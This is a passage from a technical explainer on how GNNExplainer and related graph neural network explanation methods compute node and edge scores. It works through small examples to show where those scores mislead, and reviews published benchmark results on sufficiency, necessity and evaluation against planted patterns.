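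He, Ji and Huang argue that a node's importance can't be measured directly, because a node consists of its edges and its attributes. Illuminati therefore learns an edge mask and a separate attribute mask for each node and combines them into a node score, adjusting for the number of edges. This adjustment addresses the problem that puts H first. In their tests, 87.6% of Illuminati's subgraphs kept the original prediction, compared with 77.3% for the other methods. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the node scores, because Illuminati, unlike GNNExplainer, also learns attribute weights for each node.

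### What PyG's node mask multiplies

With one weight per node, PyG multiplies all of a node's features by the sigmoid of its logit before the network runs:

x_i → x_i × sigmoid(s_i)

Here x_i is the list of features of node i and s_i is its logit. The mask scales what the node contributes through its own features. A node with weight 0 keeps all its edges and still passes on messages from other nodes.

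A node whose features are all 0 gets a score of exactly 0, wherever it is in the graph, because its weight has no gradient.

The three nodes in a row, A–B–C, show how this can be misleading. If B's feature changes from 2 to 0 while A's stays at 1 and C's at 4, A's value after two rounds is 6, of which 4 comes from C through B. Without B, the only link between A and C, A's value would be 1, yet B's node mask score is 0. H has the same problem in the larger example, since Q, R and S can reach T only through H.

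This problem can arise when features are counts or flags, such as the number of past complaints against an account, because a new account has a 0 in every position. It doesn't arise when every node has at least one non-zero feature. In a molecule, for example, each atom has a 1 in the position for its element.

The same rule applies to each entry of the node-by-feature mask, so a feature that is 0 at a node has a score of 0 there. This is why H's sum is 0 and S's sum has six terms. For an atom with a single 1 among its features, the sum is the weight of that 1, so the bias towards nodes with many features disappears.

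Node scores also depend on whether GNNExplainer learns an edge mask at the same time. In the A–B–C network, A's final value is 2a + 2b + c, where a, b and c are the nodes' features. Suppose all mask weights start at 0.5. With only the node mask on, each node starts with half of its normal contribution. With the edge mask on as well, A starts with 31% of its contribution, B with 25% and C with 12.5%, because C's feature reaches A through two weakened edges. The prediction is therefore less sensitive to C's node weight at the start, so the penalties are more likely to push C's score down. PyG's tutorial turns both masks on.

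### Why the scores crowd together

The node mask's logits start as random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, according to PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*. Almost all the starting weights are therefore between 0.45 and 0.55. As with edge weights, the default 100 steps can move a logit by about 1 in either direction. The final scores therefore lie roughly between 0.25 and 0.75, apart from the exact zeros.

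With the 200 steps used in PyG's tutorial, the range of scores widens to roughly 0.12 to 0.88. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the node accounts for 70% of the prediction or has a 70% probability of mattering.

Llorente and colleagues used PyG's node mask but took the logits as scores, so that high values would not bunch together near 1. This doesn't change the order of nodes whose logits moved, because a higher logit always gives a higher weight. But nodes with no gradient keep logits near 0, which is higher than the logit of a node that drifted down to −1. Nodes that the mask can't score can therefore rank above nodes it scored as unimportant, and anyone using logits has to move them to the bottom separately.

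### Why the order at the bottom is arbitrary

PyG's default penalties imply that the order of nodes with little influence on the prediction depends mostly on their random starting values.

PyG adds two penalties on the node weights to the loss: the mean weight, and 0.1 times the mean entropy. If n nodes have a non-zero gradient in the first step, the gradient of these penalties with respect to the logit s of one node is

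(1/n) × m(1 − m) × (1 − 0.1 × s)

where m is the node's weight. The factor m(1 − m) is the slope of the sigmoid. The 1 in the last factor comes from the size penalty. The term −0.1 × s comes from the entropy penalty, because the slope of the entropy at weight m is ln((1 − m)/m), which equals −s.

The whole expression is positive unless the logit s is above 10, which is a hundred standard deviations from the starting values. Gradient descent moves a logit against its gradient, so the penalties always push the logit down. On its own, the entropy penalty would push a weight that starts above 0.5 further up, but for nodes it is far too weak to overcome the size penalty.

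Adam's steps don't depend on the size of a steady gradient, so the factor 1/n has no effect and the logit of every such node falls by about 0.01 per step. PyG applies the penalties from the second step on, so the logit falls for 99 steps, by a little under 1 in total. A node whose logit starts at 0 ends with a weight of about 0.28. About 95% of nodes start with logits between −0.2 and 0.2 and end with weights between about 0.24 and 0.32.

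Two such nodes that start at 0.05 and −0.05 therefore end at about 0.285 and 0.265, in their starting order. The network affects that order only in the first step, which has no penalties. In that step, Adam raises a node's logit by 0.01 if its features help the prediction at all and lowers it by 0.01 if they hurt it. The resulting gap of 0.02 is small compared with the typical difference between two starting logits, about 0.14. A node that helps slightly therefore ends above a node that hurts slightly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

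Nodes with moderate influence can also end up in the lowest-scoring group. A node's weight rises only if raising it lowers the prediction loss by more than about 1/n per unit of weight, where n is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood. This threshold is 0.1 for 10 nodes and 0.01 for 100. A node with half the influence needed to meet it still loses weight, almost as fast as a node with none. The same contribution can therefore put a node near the top in a large neighbourhood and in the lowest-scoring group in a small one.

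The order of the top-ranked nodes is also less informative than it looks. Nodes that clearly pass the threshold all rise by about 0.01 per step, regardless of how far they pass it. Differences between them come from their starting values and from when their gradients begin to shrink as the network becomes confident. The scores therefore tend to form an upper and a lower group, and the gap between the groups is more informative than the order within either.

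Nodes that score exactly 0 rank below the lower group. They include nodes too far away to affect the prediction, nodes whose features are all 0, and nodes whose messages reach only units that are off when the features are at half strength. These nodes are all tied, so the ten lowest-ranked nodes in a large graph may all score 0, and their order then depends only on the sorting function.

### Published outputs that match the derivation

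The example output in DGL's documentation is the closest thing to a measurement of this drift. DGL's feature mask has the same penalties, starting spread, learning rate and number of steps as PyG's node mask, so the derivation also applies to it. In an example on the citation network Cora, the six feature weights that DGL prints lie between 0.26 and 0.30. Their logits average −0.96, the average expected from this drift for features with little influence.

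In DGL's example on the MUTAG molecules, the seven feature weights are between 0.24 and 0.30. Their logits have a standard deviation of 0.096, almost the same as that of the starting values, 0.1. Differences of this size would appear even if every feature mattered equally, so they don't justify ranking the features.

Users can easily mistake such numbers for a ranking. In a thread on DGL's forum, *Importance of features by GNNExplainer*, a user quoted these same MUTAG weights and asked how to get the importance of features for the whole graph. Someone replied that for node classification, the user could average over all nodes, which helps because the random starting values partly cancel out. For graph classification, the user's task, they said a single run is enough, but the starting values have the most effect on a single run.

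### Chance in scores built from edges

Chance also affects scores that combine edge weights, but differently. For edges, the default entropy penalty is stronger and the size penalty weaker, so the weight of an edge with no influence can drift up as well as down. By the same derivation, it drifts up if the edge's starting logit is above 0.005 times the number of edges. Starting logits are more spread out in small graphs, with a standard deviation of √(2/N) for a graph with N nodes.

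For a molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds, which PyG stores as 62 directed edges, the turning point is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.26. About 11% of the edges, or seven, start above the turning point. These edges would end with high weights even if they had almost no influence, and so would the atoms they connect under the maximum rule. In a graph with 10 nodes and 20 directed edges, about 41% of the edges start above the turning point.

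DGL's Cora example fits this pattern. It explains a one-layer network's prediction for one node, in a neighbourhood with four nodes and twelve directed edges. Seven of the edges have weights above 0.8, and the other five have weights below 0.15. In a one-layer network, only edges that run into the explained node can affect its prediction, and there are at most four of those. So at least three of the edges with weights above 0.8 have no effect on the prediction.

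Another of DGL's examples has one user, one game and three edges between them, and the prediction is about the user. Only the edge from the game to the user can affect the prediction. GNNExplainer gives that edge a weight of 0.06 and gives one of the edges that run the other way a weight of 0.92. The example uses a toy network, but ranking its edges by weight would put the only one that can affect the prediction last.

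PyG would return 0 for edges that cannot affect the prediction, but its rule doesn't cover edges with a very small effect, which can still get a high or low weight. In the example with H, P, Q, R and S, if the network had two layers instead of three, the edge Q–R could not affect T, because Q and R are both two steps from T. DGL could give that edge a weight of 0.8 anyway, and the maximum rule would still rank Q and R first.

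### Selecting nodes in PyG

PyG has functions that keep only the highest values in a mask. According to PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explanation*, the top-k option flattens the mask into one list and keeps the k highest entries. If the mask has one weight per node, these entries are nodes. In a node-by-feature mask, they are single features of single nodes, so a request for ten entries can return ten features of one node, such as ten words of one paper. The option applies the same k to the edge mask.

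The function that returns the explanation subgraph keeps every node whose mask values sum to more than 0. The sigmoid never reaches 0, so without a cutoff the function removes only nodes whose values are all exactly 0. A node that fell to 0.27 stays in the subgraph, as does one that rose to 0.73. The function removes H, whose values are all 0, along with the edges that connect Q, R and S to T.

For a graph with one type of node, PyG's drawing function shades the edges by their weights and doesn't use the node mask. The picture and a ranked list of nodes from the same run can therefore highlight different parts of the graph. To get the k highest-scored nodes from a node-by-feature mask, users have to combine each node's feature scores themselves, by sum, mean or maximum, and then sort the nodes.

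## What a high or low score means

A high GNNExplainer score means that strengthening an edge or node, with the rest of the graph at partial strength, raised the network's probability for the chosen label. Users often also take it to mean that the high-scoring part would produce the prediction on its own, and that the prediction would change without that part. Either or both of these claims can be false.

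### Sufficiency and necessity

An explanation subgraph is sufficient if the network makes the same prediction from that subgraph alone. It is necessary if the network makes a different prediction when the subgraph is missing and the rest of the graph remains. With f for the network, G for the whole graph and S for the explanation subgraph:

- sufficient: f(S) = f(G)
- necessary: f(G without S) ≠ f(G)

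In the three-edge example, where p = sigmoid(3m_a + 0m_b − 1m_c), edge a passes both tests. The probability of "yes" is 0.95 with edge a alone and 0.27 when only edge a is missing.

An explanation that aims at sufficiency is called factual, and one that aims at necessity is called counterfactual. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of explanation methods, defines a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that yields the same prediction as the whole graph, and a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the graph that alters the prediction.

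GNNExplainer is a factual method, meaning that its loss depends on how the network performs with the edges the method keeps. It never runs the network on the remaining edges. Ying and colleagues nevertheless use counterfactual language in the 2019 paper, writing that if removing a node strongly lowers the probability of the prediction, the node is "a good counterfactual explanation". This describes a node that is necessary for the prediction, whereas the objective rewards keeping edges that are sufficient for it.

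Researchers measure how necessary and sufficient an explanation is either by counting changed predictions or by tracking the model's probability. *PROVEX* (2025), which applies GNNExplainer to a system that detects computer intrusions, tracks the probability. Deleting the explanation lowered it by 0.82 on average, while keeping only the explanation lowered it by 0.15, so the selected edges were close to both necessary and sufficient.

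*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* uses the word "necessary" more loosely. It describes a molecule whose explanation contains the decisive group, a nitro group on a benzene ring, plus some bonds from other carbon rings. It calls this explanation sufficient but not necessary, because the extra bonds are not needed. Under the formula above, the explanation would be necessary, since deleting it also deletes the nitro group. The formula applies to the subgraph as a whole, so adding useless edges never counts against it.

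### Two patterns that each suffice

Suppose node v has two neighbours, x and y, that both have the feature the network looks for. The network has one layer and takes the largest incoming message instead of adding them up:

p = sigmoid(4 × max(m_x, m_y) − 2)

| Edges present | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| x and y | 0.88 |
| x only | 0.88 |
| y only | 0.88 |
| neither | 0.12 |

Suppose either of two edges, x and y, is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. GNNExplainer still gives them different scores. If the weight of x starts at 0.51 and the weight of y at 0.49, only x's message gets through, so only x has a gradient from the prediction. After 100 steps, x ends near 0.7, and the size penalty has pushed y down to about 0.3. PyG returns exactly 0 for y because y's gradient is 0 in the first step. Swapping the starting weights would swap the scores.

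A user who deletes x to check the explanation finds that the probability is still 0.88, and may mistakenly conclude that the explanation is wrong. Ignoring y because of its low score is the opposite mistake. A molecule with two nitro groups could produce the same pattern.

Deleting one node at a time does not solve the problem. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *GStarX* that two nodes can both be important even though their contribution shows only when both are missing. One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a node's effect over all the subsets of other nodes to which it could be added. Here x adds 0.76 to the probability when y is absent and nothing when y is present, so its Shapley value is 0.38. The same is true of y, so the two neighbours get equal credit, but the exact calculation has to cover every subset. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the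 Shapley value ignores the graph's structure, and their own method gives no weight to combinations of nodes that are not connected to each other.

### Edges that count only together

In a second network, v has three neighbours with the right feature, and the network predicts "yes" when at least two of them are connected to v:

p = sigmoid(2(m_d + m_e + m_f) − 3)

The probability is 0.95 with three edges, 0.73 with two, 0.27 with one and 0.05 with none. Any pair of edges is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, but no single edge is either. GNNExplainer raises all three weights to about 0.7, and their order depends only on the starting values. The two highest-scored edges are therefore a valid explanation, but so is any other pair.

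In a third network, information travels from Q through P to T, and it arrives only if both edges are present:

p = sigmoid(4 × m_QP × m_PT − 2)

The probability is 0.88 with both edges and 0.12 if either or both are missing, so the high probability requires both. Deleting either edge alone lowers the probability by 0.76. The two drops add up to 1.52, twice the effect of deleting both edges together. Ying and colleagues warned about this kind of joint contribution.

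GNNExplainer gives the top edge about the same weight in all three networks:

| Network | Weight of the top edge | Probability with only that edge deleted | Probability with only that edge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| either of two edges is enough | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| two of three edges are enough | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| both edges are needed | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Deleting an edge that GNNExplainer gives a weight of 0.7 may have no effect, or it may reverse the prediction. To find out which, the user has to delete the edge and run the network again, then do the same with groups of edges.

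### Scores without a sign

In the three-edge example, edges b and c end with almost the same low weight, but deleting b leaves the probability of "yes" at 0.88, while deleting c raises it to 0.95. A low score can therefore mean either that an edge has no effect or that it counts against the prediction.

Running GNNExplainer a second time, with "no" as the label to explain, separates the two:

| Edge | Weight when explaining "yes" | Weight when explaining "no" | Probability of "yes" if deleted |
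|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

An edge that scores low for both labels is probably irrelevant, and an edge that scores high for only one label is evidence for that label. With more than two labels, each label needs its own run.

Methods that use the absolute value of the gradient also lose the sign. They would rank c above b but would not show that c works against the prediction. *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (Akkas and Azad, 2025) gives an example from the citation network Cora. For one paper, the edge with the largest absolute Shapley value has a negative value, and removing it improves the model's result. A method that reports only non-negative scores places such an edge either among the most important or, like GNNExplainer, among the least important.

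### Weights the network never met in training

Most GNNs train on graphs whose edges are either present or absent, so training doesn't determine how they respond to an edge with a weight between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer optimises its edge weights in this range.

Suppose a network has an edge a that matters and an edge d that affects the result only at intermediate strength:

p = sigmoid(4m_a + 4t(m_d) − 2), where t(m) = 1 − |2m − 1|

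The function t is 0 when d is absent or fully present and 1 when d is at half strength. Two ordinary hidden units are enough to produce it. When every edge is either fully present or absent, the probability is 0.88 with a and 0.12 without it, whether or not d is present. But GNNExplainer starts d near 0.5, where it raises the probability, and keeps it there. It ends with a at about 0.7, d at about 0.5 and a probability of 0.99, higher than any subgraph with whole edges can reach. An edge with no effect at any strength would fall to about 0.3, so d ranks second in importance although deleting it from the graph never changes the probability.

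Researchers call this the "introduced evidence" problem, because the mask itself supplies a signal that the graph does not contain. The reverse can also happen. If the network in the Q–P–T example responds only when the combined signal is above 0.5,

p = sigmoid(8 × max(0, m_QP × m_PT − 0.5) − 2)

then the probability is still 0.88 with both edges and 0.12 when either is missing. At half strength the product is 0.25, which is below the threshold, so PyG's rule for zero gradients gives both edges a score of 0, although each is necessary.

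Keeping or removing each edge entirely avoids fractional weights, but the resulting subgraph can still be unlike anything in the training data, such as a three-atom fragment when the network was trained on whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tested how much this matters on graphs that contained either a house or a grid pattern, which determined the label. One artificial explanation method always ranked the pattern's edges first, a second assigned random scores, and a third ranked the pattern's edges last. Without retraining, the network's accuracy fell under all three methods as edges were removed, including the third, which removed uninformative edges first. When the network was retrained on the reduced graphs, removing the uninformative edges did no harm, and accuracy fell sharply once the first method had removed 10% of the edges.

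Deleting an edge can lower the predicted probability because the edge is important, or simply because the resulting graph is unlike those the model was trained on. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by testing many subgraphs instead of one. To measure sufficiency, it samples subgraphs that contain the explanation along with other parts of the graph and checks how often the prediction stays the same.

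The result also depends on what happens to nodes that lose all their edges. *PowerGraph* (2024) distinguishes soft masking, which sets the weight of a removed edge to zero, from hard masking, which can split the graph into separate pieces. In the A–B–C network from earlier, the nodes hold 1, 2 and 4, and the network adds up all final values. The full graph gives 39. If the explanation keeps only the edge A–B, the total is 16 when C stays as an isolated node and 12 when C is also removed. If the network had a cutoff at 14, its prediction would differ between these two cases.

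### Searching for the smallest deletion

Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, replaced GNNExplainer's question with a counterfactual one: what is the smallest number of edges whose deletion changes the prediction? Their method works as follows:

1. Start with every edge present and one adjustable number per edge.
2. Pass each number through the sigmoid function, and keep the edge if the result is at least 0.5.
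3. Run the trained network on the remaining whole edges.
4. If the prediction is unchanged, adjust the numbers to make the original label less likely. A second term in the loss penalises each deleted edge.
5. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, and return the smallest deletion that changed the prediction.

The cutoff in step 2 ensures that the network never receives a fractional edge, which removes the problem with edge d above. The user also doesn't need to choose the size of the explanation. In the three-edge example, the explanation would be edge a, and in the network where two of three edges are enough, it would be any two.

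In the first network of this section, the smallest deletion that changes the prediction removes both x and y, so the counterfactual method reports both redundant edges, while GNNExplainer reports one. But a counterfactual explanation can also omit an edge that the prediction needs. In the Q–P–T network, deleting either edge changes the prediction, so the explanation contains only one edge, and that edge alone does not produce the prediction.

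Lucic and colleagues compared the two methods on three of the synthetic datasets. They deleted GNNExplainer's highest-scored edges and counted how many predictions stayed the same:

| Dataset | Unchanged after deleting GNNExplainer's top edge | Unchanged after deleting as many top edges as the planted pattern has | Unchanged by CF-GNNExplainer | Edges CF-GNNExplainer deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
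| Tree-Cycles | 65% | 55% | 21% | 2.1 |
| Tree-Grid | 69% | 35% | 7% | 1.5 |
| BA-Shapes | 90% | 82% | 39% | 2.4 |

GNNExplainer was not designed to find edges whose deletion changes a prediction, but the Tree-Grid result still shows that its top-scored edges are often not the most decisive ones. Deleting one or two well-chosen edges changed 93% of the predictions, while deleting GNNExplainer's top two changed only 49%.

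Another baseline in the same paper deleted every edge around a node. On Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, this never changed the prediction for a node in a planted pattern, so the network must give such nodes the pattern's label even when they have no edges. Any deletion test is limited when a label is the network's default in this way. The empty subgraph is already sufficient for the prediction, so testing for sufficiency gives no information about the edges. Necessity is also harder to establish, because deleting edges can change the prediction only if the remaining edges favour the other label.

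CF-GNNExplainer returns the smallest deletion it finds, with no guarantee that a smaller one doesn't exist. *RACE* (2026) provides that guarantee for graphs with several types of edge by searching exactly for the smallest set of edge types whose removal changes the prediction, and it reports when no such set exists. According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), several recent methods can also add edges, so they can find when a prediction depends on the absence of an edge.

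### How often explanations pass the two tests

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* provides the most direct comparison, reporting separately the share of explanations that are necessary and the share that are sufficient. GNNExplainer used a fixed number of edges per explanation, while CF-GNNExplainer determined the number itself.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer: edges | Necessary | Sufficient | CF-GNNExplainer: edges | Necessary | Sufficient |
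|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 6 | 72% | 46% | 5.8 | 75% | 41% |
| Tree-Cycles | 6 | 100% | 60% | 3.4 | 100% | 32% |
| Mutagenicity (selected molecules) | 15 | 72% | 97% | 7.7 | 96% | 7% |
| NCI1 (anti-cancer screening) | 15 | 92% | 62% | 7.8 | 97% | 31% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 5 | 67% | 90% | 2.6 | 70% | 82% |

The results on Mutagenicity's molecules fit the theory best. GNNExplainer's subgraphs were nearly always sufficient to reproduce the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer's were nearly always necessary, meaning that deleting them changed the prediction, but they were almost never sufficient. On three of the five datasets, though, GNNExplainer's explanations were necessary more often than they were sufficient, the reverse of what its objective rewards. This may be because a few whole edges are very different from the graph with fractional edge weights that GNNExplainer optimised.

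These figures also conflict with those of Lucic and colleagues. Both groups deleted six of GNNExplainer's edges on BA-Shapes, and the prediction changed in 72% of cases in one study and 18% in the other. On Tree-Cycles, it changed in 100% and 45% of cases, respectively. Each group trained its own networks, and a network with a different default label would produce such a gap on Tree-Cycles. Necessity rates from one trained network therefore do not carry over to another, even on the same data.

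Kosan and colleagues ran a broader test of sufficiency with seven factual methods on graph classification. No method was best on every dataset, but they recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer. They attribute GNNExplainer's performance to its loss, which targets sufficiency directly, and to its use of a separate mask optimised for each graph. For some methods, sufficiency fell as the explanation grew, because an extra edge can count against the prediction.

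Necessity was low in the same benchmark. Deleting between one and ten of the highest-scored edges changed few predictions, though deleting more edges changed more of them. The share of predictions changed was lowest on datasets with large graphs, partly because the deleted edges were a smaller fraction of each graph. Ten edges are about a third of the edges in the average Mutagenicity molecule, but only 1.4% of those in the average graph in DD, a dataset of proteins.

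Necessity may be low because the method picked the wrong edges, because other patterns in the graph support the same prediction, or because the label is the network's default. Kosan and colleagues' results for counterfactual methods suggest that wrong edges are not the only cause. RCExplainer, run in its counterfactual mode, failed to change the prediction for 40% of the Mutagenicity molecules and 91% of the molecules in a dataset on activity against HIV. Since a method built to change predictions fails that often, low necessity for GNNExplainer is weak evidence against its scores.

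### Retraining without the explanation

Kosan and colleagues then tested whether the rest of each graph was enough to predict its label. They deleted the explanations, trained a new network on what remained, and divided its accuracy by the original network's. A ratio of 1 means the two networks were equally accurate.

Plots in Kosan and colleagues' appendix show that the ratio stayed close to 1 for GNNExplainer. They print figures only for SubgraphX, which searches for subgraphs with high Shapley values. Its ratio was 0.99 to 1.06 on Mutagenicity, 0.89 to 0.93 on NCI1, and 0.82 to 0.96 on IMDB-B, a set of film collaboration networks. They call these figures unreliable because they come from few graphs. In the opposite test, networks trained only on the explanations could not fully match the original predictions.

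The makeup of the Mutagenicity dataset makes the recovery less surprising. Only 448 of its 2,401 mutagenic molecules contain a nitro group attached to a benzene ring, so a network has to use other signals for the remaining 1,953. Deleting an explanation may also leave traces of it. If the deletion removes bonds but keeps the atoms, a new network can still detect that the molecule contains nitrogen and oxygen.

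This result does not mean that GNNExplainer misdescribed the original network. A network can rely entirely on one pattern while the data contain three others that would have served equally well, and a new network trained without the first will learn one of the others. *GInX-Eval* retrains to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar graphs, so it measures what the data contain rather than what the original network does. Deletion without retraining does test the original network, but on unfamiliar graphs.

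### The network and the world

A GNNExplainer score describes how one trained network responds to one input, for one chosen label. It does not identify what caused the label in the world. In Ying and colleagues' example, a network predicts basketball for a person, and the explanation is a group of friends who enjoy ball games. Deleting those friendships from the graph might change the prediction. But the person may have met these friends by playing basketball, and then ending the friendships would not change the person's interest in the sport.

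Kosan and colleagues showed chemists two ways to change the prediction for a mutagenic molecule. RCExplainer deleted one bond, while another method deleted three and removed the entire nitro group. By the formal definition, the single deletion is the better counterfactual explanation because it is smaller. The chemists preferred the larger deletion because the nitro group makes the molecule mutagenic. Some of the other altered graphs could not exist as molecules because their atoms had the wrong number of bonds.

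Part of a graph can be both necessary and sufficient for a network's prediction without causing the property being predicted. For example, if a network has learned to associate mutagenicity with a harmless group that is common in mutagenic molecules, that group can meet both conditions, but a mutagenic molecule will still be mutagenic without it. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses necessity and sufficiency only to compare how faithfully different methods describe a model. *RACE* reports both without treating them as causal probabilities.

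## How accurately the scores reflect the network

Researchers can't directly observe which edges a trained network relied on, so they test the scores in two indirect ways. In planted-pattern tests, they check whether the highest scores fall on the edges that the dataset's makers inserted to determine the label. In removal tests, they delete the highest-scored edges or features and measure how much the network's output changes. GNNExplainer did well on planted patterns in 2019. In later tests, its feature scores have done better than its edge scores, and two simple gradient methods have matched or beaten it on both.

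### The 2019 experiment

Ying and colleagues trained one GNN on each of their four synthetic datasets and explained its predictions about nodes. They treated GNNExplainer's edge weights as scores for classifying edges as part of the planted pattern or not. The usual measure of how well such scores separate the two groups is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pattern edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. If two pattern edges have weights 0.8 and 0.6 and three other edges have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pattern edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

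"GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks" compares the method with two baselines. One uses the gradient of the network's loss with respect to each edge. The other averages the attention weights of a graph attention network, which has to be trained separately, so its scores apply to a different network from the one that GNNExplainer and the gradient baseline explain.

| Dataset | GNNExplainer | Better baseline | Weaker baseline |
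|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.882 | 0.815 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.750 | 0.739 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.612 |

Ying and colleagues reported an average gain of 17.1% over the baselines and a maximum gain of 43.0%, on Tree-Grid. The 43.0% is the relative increase from 0.612 to 0.875, and the 17.1% is the average relative gain across all eight comparisons in the table. Against the better baseline alone, the average gain is 13.1%. Most of that comes from Tree-Grid, and the gain is below 5% on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles.

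The GNNExplainer paper gives weaker evidence on features. It shows one molecule and one BA-Community node for which GNNExplainer picked out the right features, while the gradient baseline gave high scores to irrelevant ones. It does not report how accurate the feature explanations are across a whole dataset.

Later comparisons on the same kind of data gave mixed results. Luo and colleagues reported that their PGExplainer improved AUC by up to 24.7% over the leading baseline in graph classification. But when the 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* retested the methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community, PGExplainer fell short of its original results. GNNExplainer did best on BA-Community, and GNN-LRP, which traces the prediction back through the layers, did best on BA-Shapes.

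Some accuracy figures also make the scores look better than they are. *Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) ranked nodes instead of edges, kept as many top nodes as the pattern contains, and counted how many were correct. Random scores did surprisingly well on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid because there are few nodes to choose from. If a node's neighbourhood has eight nodes and six of them form the cycle, a random choice of six is 75% correct on average. AUC avoids this problem because random scores get 0.5 however large the pattern is.

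### Whether the planted pattern is the right answer

The makers of a dataset know what determines its labels, but not what a network trained on them has learned to use. For this reason, Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue against the usual comparison of explanations with ground truth. They tested five explanation methods, including GNNExplainer, on three tasks of their own, which their published code calls infection, community and saturation.

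*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark, describes several ways that comparing scores with a planted pattern can fail. The network may predict correctly without relying on the pattern, or it may predict poorly and use entirely different evidence. Some planted patterns are also so easy to find that choosing a random node or edge recovers them.

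The network may need only part of the five-node house in BA-Shapes. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) compared the house with its parts and found that the square or the triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with similarly low entropy. The smaller shape is therefore the better explanation by the criterion that GNNExplainer optimises.

Comparing the scores with the whole house can penalise an accurate method. Suppose a network uses only the triangle, which has three of the house's six edges. A perfect explanation gives those three edges high scores and scores the other three like background edges. Its AUC is 0.75, because the triangle's edges score higher than every background edge, while the other three score higher than a background edge only half the time. A method that wrongly highlights the whole house gets an AUC of 1. Differences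 as small as the one between 0.925 and 0.882 in the 2019 table therefore don't show which method describes the network better.

The networks that Lucic and colleagues trained on Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid are a more extreme case, since they could label the pattern's nodes without using any of its edges.

One response to the objection is to plant better patterns. GraphXAI includes a generator, ShapeGGen, that produces many kinds of graphs with their correct explanations. On the GraphXAI data, eight leading methods failed when the correct explanation was large. Better patterns make trivial answers less likely, but planting a pattern still doesn't guarantee that a network uses it.

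*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes deriving the correct explanation from the network. For each class and each trained GNN, researchers would search for the pattern that gives the lowest entropy and use that. This requires extra computation and favours methods such as GNNExplainer that also search for low entropy.

A third response is to check whether the two measures agree. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* ranked explanation methods by agreement with the planted answer and, separately, by a combined score for necessity and sufficiency. The two rankings were strongly correlated on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and selected Mutagenicity molecules. Planted patterns can therefore be a reasonable guide to which method is better overall, even if the planted answer is wrong for an individual prediction. Tortorella (2025) still considers them the ideal basis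 for comparing methods reproducibly.

### Results across ten networks

The 2019 experiment used a single trained network per dataset, so its results could depend on what that network learned. In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained ten three-layer graph convolutional networks for graph classification, each from a different random starting point. They ran each explanation method on all ten and averaged the AUC.

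| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs (house or cycle) | 0.52 ± 0.11 | 0.67 ± 0.33 |
| MUTAG | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.27 |
| Benzene | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.20 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.24 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.03 |

GNNExplainer's scores are far below the 0.84 to 0.95 reported in 2019, and on BA-2motifs they are close to chance. The results don't contradict each other because the tasks differ, but a high score on one kind of task is evidently a poor predictor of the score on another.

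Chen and colleagues also found a possible cause on BA-2motifs. They varied the strength of the edges in graphs given to a network trained on ordinary graphs. The network was accurate only when the pattern edges and the background edges were both near full strength. In one graph that it had classified correctly, setting the pattern edges to 0.9 and the background edges to 0.3 made the prediction wrong. GNNExplainer starts with every edge near 0.5, where this network's output is unreliable.

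Their remedy is to train a substitute network on graphs with fractional edges and explain that network instead. This raised PGExplainer's AUC on MUTAG from 0.53 to 0.77 but did little for GNNExplainer, whose AUC rose from 0.515 to 0.528 on BA-2motifs and fell from 0.604 to 0.595 on Benzene. Fractional edges are therefore probably not the main reason for GNNExplainer's low AUC.

### Removal tests and unfamiliar graphs

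Removal tests need no planted answer, because they measure how the network itself responds. Their main problem is distribution shift, described earlier, in which the output changes only because the altered graph is unfamiliar to the network. For example, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy on BA-2motifs dropped when the pattern's edges stayed at full strength and the background was very weak, so a sufficiency test would have rejected the planted pattern as an explanation. On MUTAG, the network was often accurate when the supposedly important edges were weak and all the others were strong, so it may have been using the background.

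Several corrected tests try to separate the two effects. *GInX-Eval* retrains the network after each removal, which avoids unfamiliar graphs but measures what information the data contain rather than what the original network uses.

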